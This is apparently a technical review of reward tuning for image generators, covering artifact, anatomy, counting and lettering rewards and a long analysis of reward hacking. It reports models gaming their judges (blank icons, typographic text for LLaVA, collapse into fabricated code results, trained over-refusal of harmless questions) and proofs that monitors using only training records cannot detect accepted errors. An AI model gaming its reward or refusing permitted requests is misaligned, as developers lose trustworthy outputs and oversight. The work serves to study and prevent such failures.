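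EvalAlign, a more relevant benchmark, uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to grade how faithfully an image represents real things. The small base model scored 0.764, and its tuned versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. Even T2I-R1, which combines several rewards, scored only 0.769. By this measure, tuning had little effect on faithfulness.

### Adding a reward for artifacts

The extra score, ArtifactReward, comes from prompting an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. As with the caption question of McAllister and colleagues, the reward depends on the balance between "yes" and "no", but here "no" earns the higher score.

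Nobody retrains the model's weights. Instead, an automatic procedure rewrites the question using about 200 labeled images. It begins with a plain question about unrealistic artifacts and collects the images that the model gets wrong. A language model then considers several of these mistakes and proposes new wordings. The procedure scores every wording by

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes", and $y$ is 1 for an image with artifacts and 0 for a clean one. For an image with artifacts, a confident and correct $p = 0.9$ scores −0.11, while an undecided $p = 0.5$ scores −0.69. The best wordings go into the next round.

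The paper's example of a final question is more specific than the first one. It mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, but doesn't name hands or limbs. It also tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, compared with 133 for the next best judge, ImageReward. The paper does not say whether the labeled images used to refine the question overlap with these pairs. If they do, the result overstates ArtifactReward's accuracy.

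Adding this score to each of the four rewards raised realism in all eight comparisons in the table. For the small model, it also raised EvalAlign's faithfulness score to between 0.876 and 0.930. Aesthetic scores sometimes fell, mainly because the colors were less exaggerated. Since the base model and most of the training recipe stayed the same, these gains suggest that the defects had survived largely because the original rewards barely penalized them. But GPT-4o and other models did all of the benchmark scoring, and no human count supports the claim that artifacts became rarer.

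### Hands and limbs

The closest thing to a direct test of persistence comes from Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*. They trained two open generators, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, on preference pairs, and varied how they made the pairs while keeping the prompts, the number of pairs and the training settings the same. Gemini 3 Pro then checked images for 500 prompts about people, using the lenient instructions described earlier. The table gives the percentage of images in which it found an anatomical error:

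| Preferred and rejected images in each pair | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 41.7 | 87.3 |
| Two images of the same prompt, ranked by a reward | 41.5 | 82.3 |
| Highest- and lowest-reward images from a larger pool | 37.1 | 80.4 |
| Real photograph and damaged copy | 35.6 | 78.3 |
| Verified generated image and damaged copy | 29.3 | 77.5 |

Training FLUX on ordinary reward-ranked pairs changed its error rate by only 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error of roughly 2 points for five images per prompt. The same kind of training lowered SDXL's error rate by 5 points.

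The reward reflected anatomy to some extent, because pairs with a wider gap in reward brought FLUX down to 37.1%. Two images chosen without such a gap can differ in light, pose, clothing and background, and any of these may decide which one ranks higher. Li and colleagues removed most of this confusion by making damaged copies of images, in which they redrew one body part or altered the figure's skeleton. Eleven annotators kept 10,652 of about 25,000 candidate pairs. The two images in a pair are nearly identical outside the damaged region, so the generator learns mainly from the anatomical error.

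Better anatomy didn't always raise a general preference score. When the team trained FLUX on the damaged copies with the standard method, the anatomical error rate fell by 12 points, but the HPSv3 score also dropped, from 10.31 to 9.68. A developer choosing by HPSv3 alone would have kept the base model. The team's full method gives the damaged region more weight and stops widening the gap between the two images once it reaches a set size. This method cut the error rate to 28.9% and raised HPSv3 slightly, to 10.36.

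Eleven people also checked images from the base models and from the full method on all 500 prompts. They found anatomical errors in 45.2% of the base FLUX images and 26.8% of the tuned ones. For SDXL, the rate fell from 97.5% to 85.7%. Gemini's decisions matched theirs 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer images in three of the four sets. For base SDXL, its rate was 10 percentage points lower than theirs.

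Human raters counted anatomical errors before and after tuning. Their counts show that a generator can unlearn these errors when the training data target them, but not what happens when the errors go unpenalized. The 41.5% figure for ordinary ranking comes from Gemini alone, because the human raters did not examine that version.

Error rates also depend heavily on the prompts. When the images were generated from another data set's 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dance, drama and acrobatics, Gemini detected errors in 22.3% of the base FLUX images, about half the rate on the first set. The full method lowered this to 17.6%. A tuned generator's rate on one set of prompts therefore can't be compared with a base model's rate on another.

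Some evidence suggests that tuning can make images easier to detect as AI-generated. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps with UnifiedReward 2.0, a judge that gives one score to the whole image. A separate AI-image detector then estimated the probability that each image was real. The average fell from 0.211 for the base model to 0.149 after tuning.

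The team also trained a detector to draw boxes around defects, and subtracted a penalty from the reward inside those boxes. With this change the average rose to 0.228. But the baseline methods also drifted toward illustrations and anime, which would look less real even without defects, so the drop to 0.149 is weak evidence that malformed bodies or objects became more common.

### Counts

In counting, by contrast, the reward directly penalizes a wrong number. Zhang and Liu tested the public Flow-GRPO model on 80 counting prompts that were not in its training data. The success rate rose from 55% before tuning to 94% after. The training data contained only 160 distinct counting prompts, which the algorithm reused many times. Both success rates come from the same object detector that the reward used.

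The rule for turning the detector's findings into a score also matters. GenEval's official rule rejects extra objects only on prompts that test counting. On other prompts, it requires *at least* the requested number of each object, so a picture of two dogs passes for "a photo of a dog". The reward used to train Flow-GRPO gives full marks only for the exact number, whether or not the prompt tests counting.

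Zhang and Liu scored the same images under both rules:

| Success rate (%) | Base, official rule | Base, exact number | Tuned, official rule | Tuned, exact number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Two objects | 78 | 50 | 99 | 95 |
| Counting | 55 | 55 | 94 | 94 |

On single-object prompts, 14% of the base model's images passed the official rule despite containing an extra object, compared with about 2% after tuning. The official score started at 98%, so it could hardly reflect this improvement. Across all 553 prompts, the share of images that passed only because the official rule overlooks extra objects fell from 13% to under 3%. The training data contained no single-object prompts, so the generator must have learned from other prompts to draw the right number of objects.

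If the developers had used the official rule as the reward, an extra dog would have been an unpenalized defect on these prompts. The theory predicts that extra dogs would then have stayed about as common, except where training on counting prompts happened to remove them. Training the two versions side by side would test this cleanly and with fairly few resources, but nobody has done it.

A detector can also record a defect where a person would see none, as with the purple toy that the base model draws for "a purple bear". The base model failed this prompt on all 128 attempts, but when Zhang and Liu rescored the sampled images with "teddy bear" as the expected object, every one passed. An automatic count would therefore show this defect persisting at a rate of 100% after tuning with a KL penalty. The model tuned without the penalty switched to drawing an animal, so part of its measured gain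 on color prompts comes from adopting the detector's categories.

The 94% also covers only the number of objects. An image in which the detector recognizes five loaves gets full marks even if two of them merge into the baker's sleeve. The study included no human evaluation.

### Lettering

Misspellings also become less common when a text reader supplies the reward. Zhang and Liu tested a second public Flow-GRPO model, trained on text rendering, with 200 new prompts that each ask for a quoted phrase. Training raised the share of images in which the reader found the exact phrase from 19% to 64%. The share rose from 28% to 73% for phrases of up to 13 characters, and from 10% to 51% for phrases of 17 or more. The average reward, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.54 to 0.92. A developer who saw only the reward might think the problem was nearly solved, but more than a third of the images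 still had the wrong text.

Even an exact match under this rule can contain an error. The reward ignores capitalization and spaces, and it gives full marks if the requested phrase appears anywhere in the text that the reader finds. A sign that reads BAKERYY contains BAKERY, so the extra letter does not lower the score.

Malformed letters are a separate problem, because a text reader can recognize a word correctly even if one letter has a missing or merged stroke. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, tested how well models mark such letters. PP-OCRv5, a standard text reader, cannot report them, so it marked none. In English text, GPT-5.5 marked 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36%. The team's own model, TextDART, marked 79%, with about one false alarm for every four marks.

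A reward that doesn't penalize malformed letters can reinforce them. Suppose the baker's shop should have two signs, BAKERY and OPEN. In image A, both signs have the right letters, but the N in OPEN lacks a stroke. In image B, OPEN is perfect, but the other sign reads BAKRY. The text reader transcribes both of A's signs correctly, so A scores 1.0. B is missing one of the ten requested letters, so it scores 0.9. If these two images form a group, A has an advantage of +1 and B has −1. The update makes everything in A more likely, including the broken N, and everything in B less likely, including the perfect OPEN.

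TextDART instead finds each piece of text, transcribes it and marks malformed letters. For each requested phrase, the reward is the average of a spelling score $s$ and a letter-quality score $d$:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}d, \qquad d = \max\left(1 - \frac{a}{L},\ 0\right)$$

Here $a$ counts the malformed letters, with more weight for a whole ruined word or block, and $L$ is the length of the text. The broken OPEN in image A scores about 0.75, and the perfect one in B scores 1. BAKERY scores 1 in A, and BAKRY scores about 0.92 in B. A completely missing phrase scores zero.

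The accompanying training method, SCANNER, compares each phrase only with the same phrase in the other images of the group and applies the result to the part of the image where the phrase appears. Image A gets credit for BAKERY and a penalty for OPEN, and image B gets the opposite. The method starts with a whole-image score and gradually shifts to the regional ones, because the position of the text isn't settled in the early, noisy steps.

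The team tuned Qwen-Image-2512, which already renders text well, with several rewards. The table shows results for English prompts. Word accuracy comes from an existing benchmark, and TextDART itself measured letter quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Word accuracy | Letter quality, requested text | Letter quality, unrequested text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.4% | 0.899 | 0.252 |
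| PP-OCRv5 | 83.2% | 0.876 | 0.273 |
| TextPecker | 87.0% | 0.918 | 0.269 |
| TextDART with SCANNER | 87.8% | 0.970 | 0.496 |

TextPecker, an earlier judge, also marks malformed letters but gives the whole image one score. With TextDART's regional scores averaged into one number per image and ordinary Flow-GRPO training, letter quality for requested text reached only 0.924. Much of the gain to 0.970 therefore seems to come from applying the scores region by region.

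The last column comes closest to measuring whether defects in lettering persist. Generators often add unrequested text, such as the small print on a menu or a book cover. Neither tuning with the text reader nor TextPecker changed the quality of these letters much. This test multiplies the penalty by five, so a text scores zero once a fifth of its weighted length is defective. The low scores therefore don't mean that three quarters of the letters are malformed.

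With the text reader as judge, the quality of requested letters fell slightly, from 0.899 to 0.876, possibly because malformed letters became more common. In the weaker generator FLUX.1-dev, however, the same kind of reward raised word accuracy from 50.3% to 68.6% and letter quality from 0.464 to 0.726. A text reader seems to help while a generator still makes many errors that the reader can detect, and to help less once most of the remaining errors are malformed letters. In a separate comparison of training curves, the version trained with the text reader leveled off and then declined late in training, while the one trained with TextDART continued to improve.

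Ten people compared the four versions of Qwen-Image-2512 without knowing which was which. For text accuracy, they chose the version trained with TextDART 46.8% of the time, the TextPecker version 22.5%, the base model 21.3% and the version trained with PP-OCRv5, a text reader, 9.4%. This supports the suspicion that tuning against PP-OCRv5 made the lettering worse. But the participants picked the best of four images and did not count errors, so a version only slightly worse than the others could still be chosen rarely.

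### Human counts and model scores

None of these studies had people count a generator's defects before and after ordinary reward tuning. The claims about persistence and growth rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Structural defects appear with every reward | Hong and colleagues | Selected pictures |
| Rewards without an artifact term do not make artifacts rarer | Hong and colleagues | Score from ArtifactReward |
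| Ordinary reward-ranked pairs leave anatomical errors in FLUX unchanged | Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Pairs that target anatomy reduce anatomical errors | Li and colleagues | Count by eleven people, and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Realism can fall during tuning | Hong and colleagues; Zhang, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o; detector of AI-generated images |
| Wrong counts become rarer when penalized | Zhang and Liu | The detector used in training |
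| Malformed letters in unrequested text persist | Hu, Zhang and colleagues | Score from TextDART |
| Requested lettering gets worse with a text reader as judge | Hu, Zhang and colleagues | Score from TextDART; choices by ten people |

The stripes that McAllister and colleagues saw late in long training runs belong with the selected pictures.

Large human counts of defects do exist for generators as released. For *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed 600 images from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX to 29 participants and kept the data from the 23 who passed reliability checks. The prompts described deliberately complicated scenes. Most participants found no defect in 136 of the images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of the images of people and hands. The two groups of images were nearly equal in size, so these counts are roughly 45% and 6% of their groups.

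For their defect detector, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had 112 annotators examine 30,096 images from four recent open generators. About 25% of the images had no defects, and 59% had at least one visual artifact, such as a malformed hand or garbled text. The rest had no visual artifacts but departed from the prompt.

Both studies show that defects remain common in finished generators, which have particular trouble drawing people and hands. Neither study includes the same generators before tuning, so the defects could have come from pretraining, survived the tuning or increased during it. Defect counts also vary between annotators. When 16 new annotators examined 1,151 test images from the larger study, they reported artifacts in about 23% of the images in which the first group had found none. A difference of a few percentage points between a base model and its tuned version could therefore come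 from a change of annotators.

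## Tolerating a defect and exploiting the judge

Developers need to know why a defect persists or spreads, because a small penalty may remove a defect that doesn't affect the judge's score but be too weak to remove one that raises it.

### Three causes

Tolerance means a defect survives tuning because no training signal opposes it. Incidental spread means the defect becomes more frequent as a side effect of other changes, even though the judge does not score defective images above otherwise identical images without it. Exploitation means the generator learns to produce the defect more often because the judge scores defective images above correct ones.

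None of the three requires the generator to intend to deceive the judge, and the generator receives no description of the judge. If a sixth finger raises the score, the update makes sixth fingers more likely in the same way that it makes warm light more likely.

Researchers usually discuss exploitation under the name of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ (here, two versions of a generator) for which

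$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected rewards. If $J_1$ is the judge's average score and $J_2$ is how much people value the pictures, some change to the generator raises the score and makes the pictures worse. Ties don't count. A change that ruins the hands but leaves the average score exactly as it was does not make the judge hackable.

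Exploitation fits this definition because replacing well-formed hands with malformed ones raises the score and makes the pictures worse. Incidental spread can also fit. If the judge rewards visible hands, a generator that shows more of them scores higher, but people may like its pictures less because some of those hands are malformed. Tolerance alone does not fit because the defect doesn't change the score.

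A developer can't use the definition to tell which of these is happening, because it concerns what could happen under some change to the generator. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable. If the reward omits only the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. But a generator draws features with certain probabilities, and a robot that cleaned rooms with certain probabilities could clean only the attic half the time and nothing the other half. Its reward and its true value would both be 0.5, while a robot that always cleaned only the kitchen would have a reward of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such policies are allowed,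 two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. A judge that ignores fingers is therefore hackable even if tuning never makes fingers worse.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower standard and counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than a base policy's. The tuned generators that people preferred to the untuned versions on the Arena leaderboard would not count, even if a defect had spread in them because the judge rewarded it.

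### Clear cases of exploitation

In an early case from 2023, Black and colleagues based their reward on descriptions by the vision-language model LLaVA. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA was susceptible to this kind of exploit, known as a typographic attack.

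The lettering and the wrong number of turtles in this picture probably have different causes. Erasing the words would presumably lower the score, so the generator exploits the judge through the lettering. With the words in place, LLaVA might report six turtles whether the picture shows six or eight, in which case the judge merely tolerates the wrong count. Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such outcomes. They selected by hand the last version of each generator before its pictures deteriorated.

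Another change in their experiments is harder to classify. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like or artistic as the generator trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues suggest that most pretraining pictures of animals doing such things may be illustrations, so the style would be a side effect of learning to draw the content. They also suggest that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, so that the style itself raised the reward. Redrawing the same scenes as photographs and scoring both versions with LLaVA could settle the question.

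In a recent example from Amazon, Sequeira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Handcrafted to Generative*, tuned a version of FLUX.2 to draw icons for the Alexa+ assistant. At the small display size, neighboring lines merged into solid shapes in about 85% of the base model's icons, so they based the reward on a program that counts crowded spots. In early training runs, the generator learned to leave the canvas nearly empty or shrink the icon into a corner, both of which brought the count to zero.

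The crowding score in the final recipe shows why this pays. For an icon with $n$ crowded spots, up to three, it is

$$\frac{2}{1+n} - 1$$

An empty canvas has no crowded spots and earns the maximum score of 1, while a complete icon with two crowded spots earns −0.33. A flawless icon would also earn 1, but during training the empty canvas competes with the icons that the generator can draw, and it scores higher than those.

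Sequeira and colleagues closed this route with a penalty for sparse drawings:

$$p_{\text{blank}} = -\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\rho}{\rho_0}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of black pixels, $\rho_0$ is the average share in previously collected icons, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A fixed penalty below a cutoff had failed because all the near-empty images in a group received the same penalty, which gave the model no signal to draw more. The final recipe also uses a vision-language model to check that the icon shows the requested object. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, passed 15.7% of the base model's icons and 58.7% of the tuned model's.

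### Three tests

A developer can look for exploitation in three ways. The most direct is to compare the scores of defective images with those of otherwise identical images without the defect. The developer can also check whether the defect is concentrated among the images whose scores rose during tuning, or track the defect rate per opportunity during training.

To see how the tests differ, suppose again that half of the base model's images of the baker show hands and that 40% of those hands are malformed. The developer generates one image from the base model and one from the tuned model for each prompt, with different noise, and notes which tuned images score higher than their counterparts. Consider four possible outcomes:

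- **Tolerance.** Only the light affects the score, and the hands do not change.
- **Incidental spread through more hands.** Only visible hands affect the score, and the tuned model shows them in 90% of images.
- **Incidental spread through lost skill.** Only the light affects the score, but noisy updates raise the share of malformed hands to 60%.
- **Exploitation.** The judge adds 0.07 points for a malformed hand, perhaps because it counts the extra finger as a bread roll. With $\beta = 0.04$, the odds formula makes such images about six times as likely relative to all others. They grow from 20% to 60% of the output, and images with sound hands shrink from 30% to 15%.

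| Outcome | Score of defective image minus clean twin | Defective share of images that gained / of all tuned images | Malformed share of visible hands, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0 | 20% / 20% | 40%, 40% |
| More hands | 0 | 40% / 36% | 40%, 40% |
| Lost skill | 0 | 30% / 30% | 40%, 60% |
| Exploitation | +0.07 | 100% / 60% | 40%, 80% |

Only the twin comparison separates exploitation from other explanations. Even without exploitation, malformed hands become concentrated among the images whose scores rose when the generator shows more hands, because showing a hand raises an image's score and some hands are malformed. The share of hands that are malformed also rises when the generator loses skill.

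But the twin comparison can't show that tuning acted on the difference. The generator may never draw the defect that the judge favors, or larger differences in score may outweigh that preference. The result also depends on which images the developer repairs, since a judge may favor an extra finger only in some scenes, such as when the hand is next to bread. A convincing case for exploitation therefore needs both a positive twin difference and a rising defect rate per opportunity. The evidence would be even stronger if the defect no longer spread after the developer removed the judge's preference and repeated the training.

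### The newly rewarded failure rate

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies concentration in models that answer questions about images, so its results do not directly concern image generators. The models' main task was to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, decided whether each answer from the tuned model was "hacking", for example because it refused a question for no good reason.

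The overall hacking rate is the share of all the tuned model's answers that receive this label. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) counts only the questions on which the tuned model's answer $y_{\text{RL}}$ earned a higher training reward than the starting model's answer $y_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\left[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

The NRFR exceeded the overall rate for both the smallest and the largest model, with each of two rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

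An NRFR above the overall rate does not prove that tuning created the defect. The large model labeled only the tuned model's answers for hacking, so the calculation doesn't distinguish new failures from old ones. Suppose a developer applies it to 100 prompts for pictures of bakers, and the hands are malformed for the same 30 prompts before and after tuning. If the score rose for 40 prompts, including 20 of those 30, the NRFR is 50% and the overall rate is 30%, although tuning created no malformed hands. This could happen if tuning improved the light mostly in close-ups, where the hands were already bad. The two rates can also be equal when tuning creates many new defects, as in the lost-skill case above.

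To count new failures, the developer has to inspect both models' images for each prompt and count the changes in each direction. If each model malforms hands in 20% of images and the images are independent, about 16 of 100 prompts will go from sound to malformed by chance and about 16 will go the other way, so only a difference between the two counts indicates a change. When Sequeira and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their icons, 530 of 1,000 requested objects went from failing to passing and 40 went from passing to failing.

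Yao and colleagues do have better evidence of harm than the NRFR. When a judge scored both answers to each question from 0 to 10, the smallest model's average fell by 0.98 points after training with a reward that checked only whether the model answered or refused. That reward also shows how the twin comparison can mislead. On a harmless question, it gave 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing, so replacing a refusal with an answer gained 3 points. On a risky question, it gave −3 for answering and 3 for refusing. The main training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones. Before smaller adjustments to the reward, refusing everything would earn about 0.12 points on average, and answering everything about −0.12. A model that can't reliably tell the questions apart can therefore gain by refusing too often, even though the reward penalizes every refusal of a harmless question.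 An image generator could likewise learn a habit that earns points on some prompts and carry it over to prompts where it loses them.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) included the control that the NRFR lacks, training programming models on the same tasks with either a weak set of tests or a much more thorough one as judge. Wrong programs that passed the weak tests earned the same reward as correct ones. In the main model, programs that passed the weak tests but failed the thorough ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong program. After 400 steps, the model trained on the thorough tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks than the one trained on the weak tests.

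These results look like tolerance. In about 12% of the groups with any program that passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the thorough ones, so training in those groups rewarded only suspect code. Zhang still found no growth. About half of the suspect programs were wrong, while the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the thorough tests. The models were small and the runs short, so the result doesn't rule out later growth.

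### Wrong credit under weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed wrong credit over time in a study of written answers to medical and scientific questions. The training judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 rounds, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check, and three stronger models reviewed them. The "exploitation rate" is

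$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $w$ is the weight of a criterion, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three reviewers reject it.

| Training judge | Medical answers | Scientific answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This comparison is better evidence about the cause than the NRFR is, because the runs differed only in their training judge. Wrong credit grew with the weak judge but not with the strong one. With the weak judge, scores on a separate medical benchmark also peaked at round 200 and later lost a quarter of their gain.

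The rate could have risen even if the number of wrong credits did not, because its denominator changes. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at the start and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. There may have been fewer genuine improvements left to make. However, Mahmoud and colleagues report that training produced more errors of the same kinds, which suggests that the number of wrong credits also grew.

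The rate also does not show that the judge favored wrong answers over right ones. The judge's most common error was to give credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. A complete answer would have earned the same credit, so this error resembles the accepted errors in the growth model of Moya and colleagues, which can spread without ever outscoring a correct output.

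### What counts as a hack

Researchers disagree about whether to call such errors reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and colleagues apply the term to the duplicated limbs and warped rackets that appeared with all of their rewards. They argue that the generator gets high scores without learning to draw coherent objects because the rewards all miss the same flaws. Moya and colleagues call every accepted error a hack, whatever its origin. This broader usage is reasonable because a rising reward no longer guarantees progress once some of the passing outputs are wrong.

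Others use narrower definitions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, calls an accepted error exploitable only if it depends on an output property that the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce. Zhang distinguishes learned exploitation from the selection of errors that the model already made. The strictest definition limits "hacking" to errors that the reward favors.

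The broad use is reasonable for warning people that bad pictures can score highly, but it is a poor guide to causes. Hong and colleagues say that the generator exploits a loophole. However, the rewards they trained with mostly gave equal scores to images with and without artifacts, or did little better than chance at telling them apart, as we would expect if the rewards tolerated the defects. To support their statement that models achieve higher scores by bypassing structural correctness, they would also need to show that distorted images outscore repaired copies of themselves.

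### Choosing a remedy

The distinction matters most when a developer decides what to change. Take a judge that ignores malformed hands and another that adds 0.07 points for them, with 20% of the base model's images defective and $\beta = 0.04$. The odds formula gives these defect rates per image:

| Change to training | Judge ignores the defect | Judge adds 0.07 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
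| Double the KL penalty | 20% | 38% |
| Add a detector that deducts 0.05 points | 7% | 30% |

Keeping the generator closer to the base model, whether directly or by stopping training early, limits exploitation but does not reduce a tolerated defect. Deducting reward when a detector finds the defect works well for a tolerated defect, but an exploited defect stays above its original rate until the deduction exceeds the judge's bonus. For an exploited defect, it is better to remove the bonus, for example by correcting the judge so that it no longer counts fingers as rolls.

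Neither remedy addresses the cause of incidental spread. If the judge rewards visible hands, the developer can reduce that reward or use prompts that fix how many hands appear. If noisy updates have damaged the generator's skill, a less noisy training method is the natural choice.

A model can also learn to exploit an added check. Yao and colleagues tried to reward answers for using evidence from the image. When a program checked for that evidence by matching keywords, the hacking rate rose in all four models, from 25.5% to 27.7% in the smallest. When a vision-language model did the checking, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, but that test used a different task, questions about charts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect.

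A better judge does not help with a defect that its instructions leave out. Even with the strong judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, reviewers who used the list of criteria preferred the tuned model's answers, while reviewers without it preferred the base model's. Tuning mainly improved completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined.

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of judge error. A method that withstands random mistakes may therefore fail against a mistake that the generator can learn to trigger.

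### When tolerance turns into exploitation

A defect that the judge tolerates can become one that it rewards during training, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a sixth finger doesn't affect the score when the hand is empty but adds 0.1 points when the hand holds bread. If 10% of the six-fingered hands hold bread at first, the average bonus is 0.01 points, which a test on a small sample would not distinguish from zero. If tuning then favors pictures of bakers with their arms full, and the share rises to 80%, the average bonus rises to 0.08 points. Bread became more common for reasons unrelated to the extra finger, but the generator now often triggers a preference in the judge that it rarely triggered before.

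Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied when such a preference takes hold. They trained language models on arithmetic with a judge that accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase, in addition to all correct answers. About 20% of the models' answers were correct at the start, so including the phrase usually paid. Two quantities largely determined the outcome. One was how often the phrase appeared before training. The other was its conditional advantage:

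$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain phrase $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage a perfect judge would give each of them. $C(t)$ is positive if outputs with the phrase tend to be better than average.

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With the word "python", for example, the model began to write code with made-up results, and according to Gupta and Joshi only 0.6% of its answers were correct at the end, compared with 85.6% under a correct judge. Rare phrases with a negative advantage faded away, while those with a positive advantage became more common because the model learned them along with correct behavior. Eventually nearly every answer passed, and improvement stalled.

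The last pattern is the most worrying for image tuning because the defect starts out rare and appears alongside qualities the judge rewards. If malformed hands occur mainly in otherwise attractive pictures, tuning can make them common enough to trigger a preference in the judge that the initial test missed. No study has yet tested this in an image generator.

Whether a model exploits its judge also depends partly on chance. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a language model trained on mathematics problems against a pass/fail judge. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, much like the blank icons. A developer who saw only one of the other five runs would have found no exploitation.

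The judge's accuracy can also decline as the generator improves. In another study from the survey, a judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers should therefore repeat the twin comparison at several points in training, each time with images from the current generator.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty judge with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so in one round in ten overcame most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse took one round in two. In most cases the models kept the triggering phrase and learned to include it in correct answers, which satisfied both judges.

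## What human audits reveal and how they can correct training

Tuning a generator against a judge produces a complete log of prompts, images, scores and weight changes, but developers can't tell from the log which high-scoring images are wrong. They have to find that out another way, usually by having people look at the images.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove this for a judge that passes or fails each output and never fails a correct one. Their training record contains every prompt, output and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It leaves out only feedback about correctness from sources other than the judge.

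Suppose the judge passes signs that read either BAKERY or BAKRY. A lenient standard counts both spellings as correct, while a strict one counts only BAKERY, so under the strict standard every BAKRY that passes is an accepted error. If one training run is done under each standard, with the same initial weights and random choices, the first round produces the same images, scores and update in both runs, because the judge's verdicts don't depend on the standard. The same is true of every later round, so the two runs leave identical records.

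Any alarm computed from the record therefore goes off under both rulebooks or under neither. If the alarm involves chance, its detection rate under the strict rulebook equals its false-alarm rate under the lenient one. This is Proposition 4.1, and it holds for a record of any length.

People can see that BAKRY is wrong because they know how to spell, and that knowledge is not part of the record. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can rule out some rulebooks, in which case their proof no longer applies. A monitor can therefore succeed, but only by using information beyond the judge's verdicts.

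Knowing that some of the passing signs are wrong is not enough to find them. A reversed rulebook that allows only BAKRY is absurd as English, but it fits the judge's verdicts as well as the strict one does. If a monitor labels a sign as wrong, the label is right under one of these rulebooks and wrong under the other. The monitor's error probabilities under the two rulebooks add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more (Proposition 4.2).

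Perhaps training could reduce the errors without identifying them. Let $p_H$ be the share of outputs that are accepted errors and $p_G$ the share that are correct. Moya and colleagues call a correction selective if errors become rarer and correct outputs do not:

$$\dot{p}_H < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \dot{p}_G \ge 0$$

The reversed rulebook swaps the two groups, so the same update would need $\dot{p}_G < 0$ and $\dot{p}_H \ge 0$ under that rulebook. No update can meet both sets of conditions, so no correction based on the record alone can guarantee selective control (Proposition 4.3).

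The KL penalty is a correction of this kind. If training follows the exact gradient from the base model and the pass rate rises by $\Delta p$, Moya and colleagues show that the share of accepted errors can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta p}{2\beta}}$$

For a pass rate that rises from 60% to 80% with $\beta = 0.04$, this limit is about 1.6, which has no effect because a share can't change by more than 1. Limiting the change to 10 percentage points would take a $\beta$ of 10. Even then, the penalty would hold the errors near their original rate, whether that rate was high or low.

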